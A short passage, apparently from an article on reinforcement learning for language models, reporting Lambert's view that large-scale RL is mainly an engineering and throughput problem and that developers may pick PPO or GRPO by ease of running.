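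Developers also choose a method for reasons other than accuracy, such as whether their software supports it and how well it keeps thousands of GPUs busy. Lambert describes reinforcement learning at the largest scale as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, and thinks the learning signal comes mainly from work on the training data. If so, a developer may gain more from better problems and tests than from a better critic, and may choose between PPO and GRPO largely by which is easier to run.
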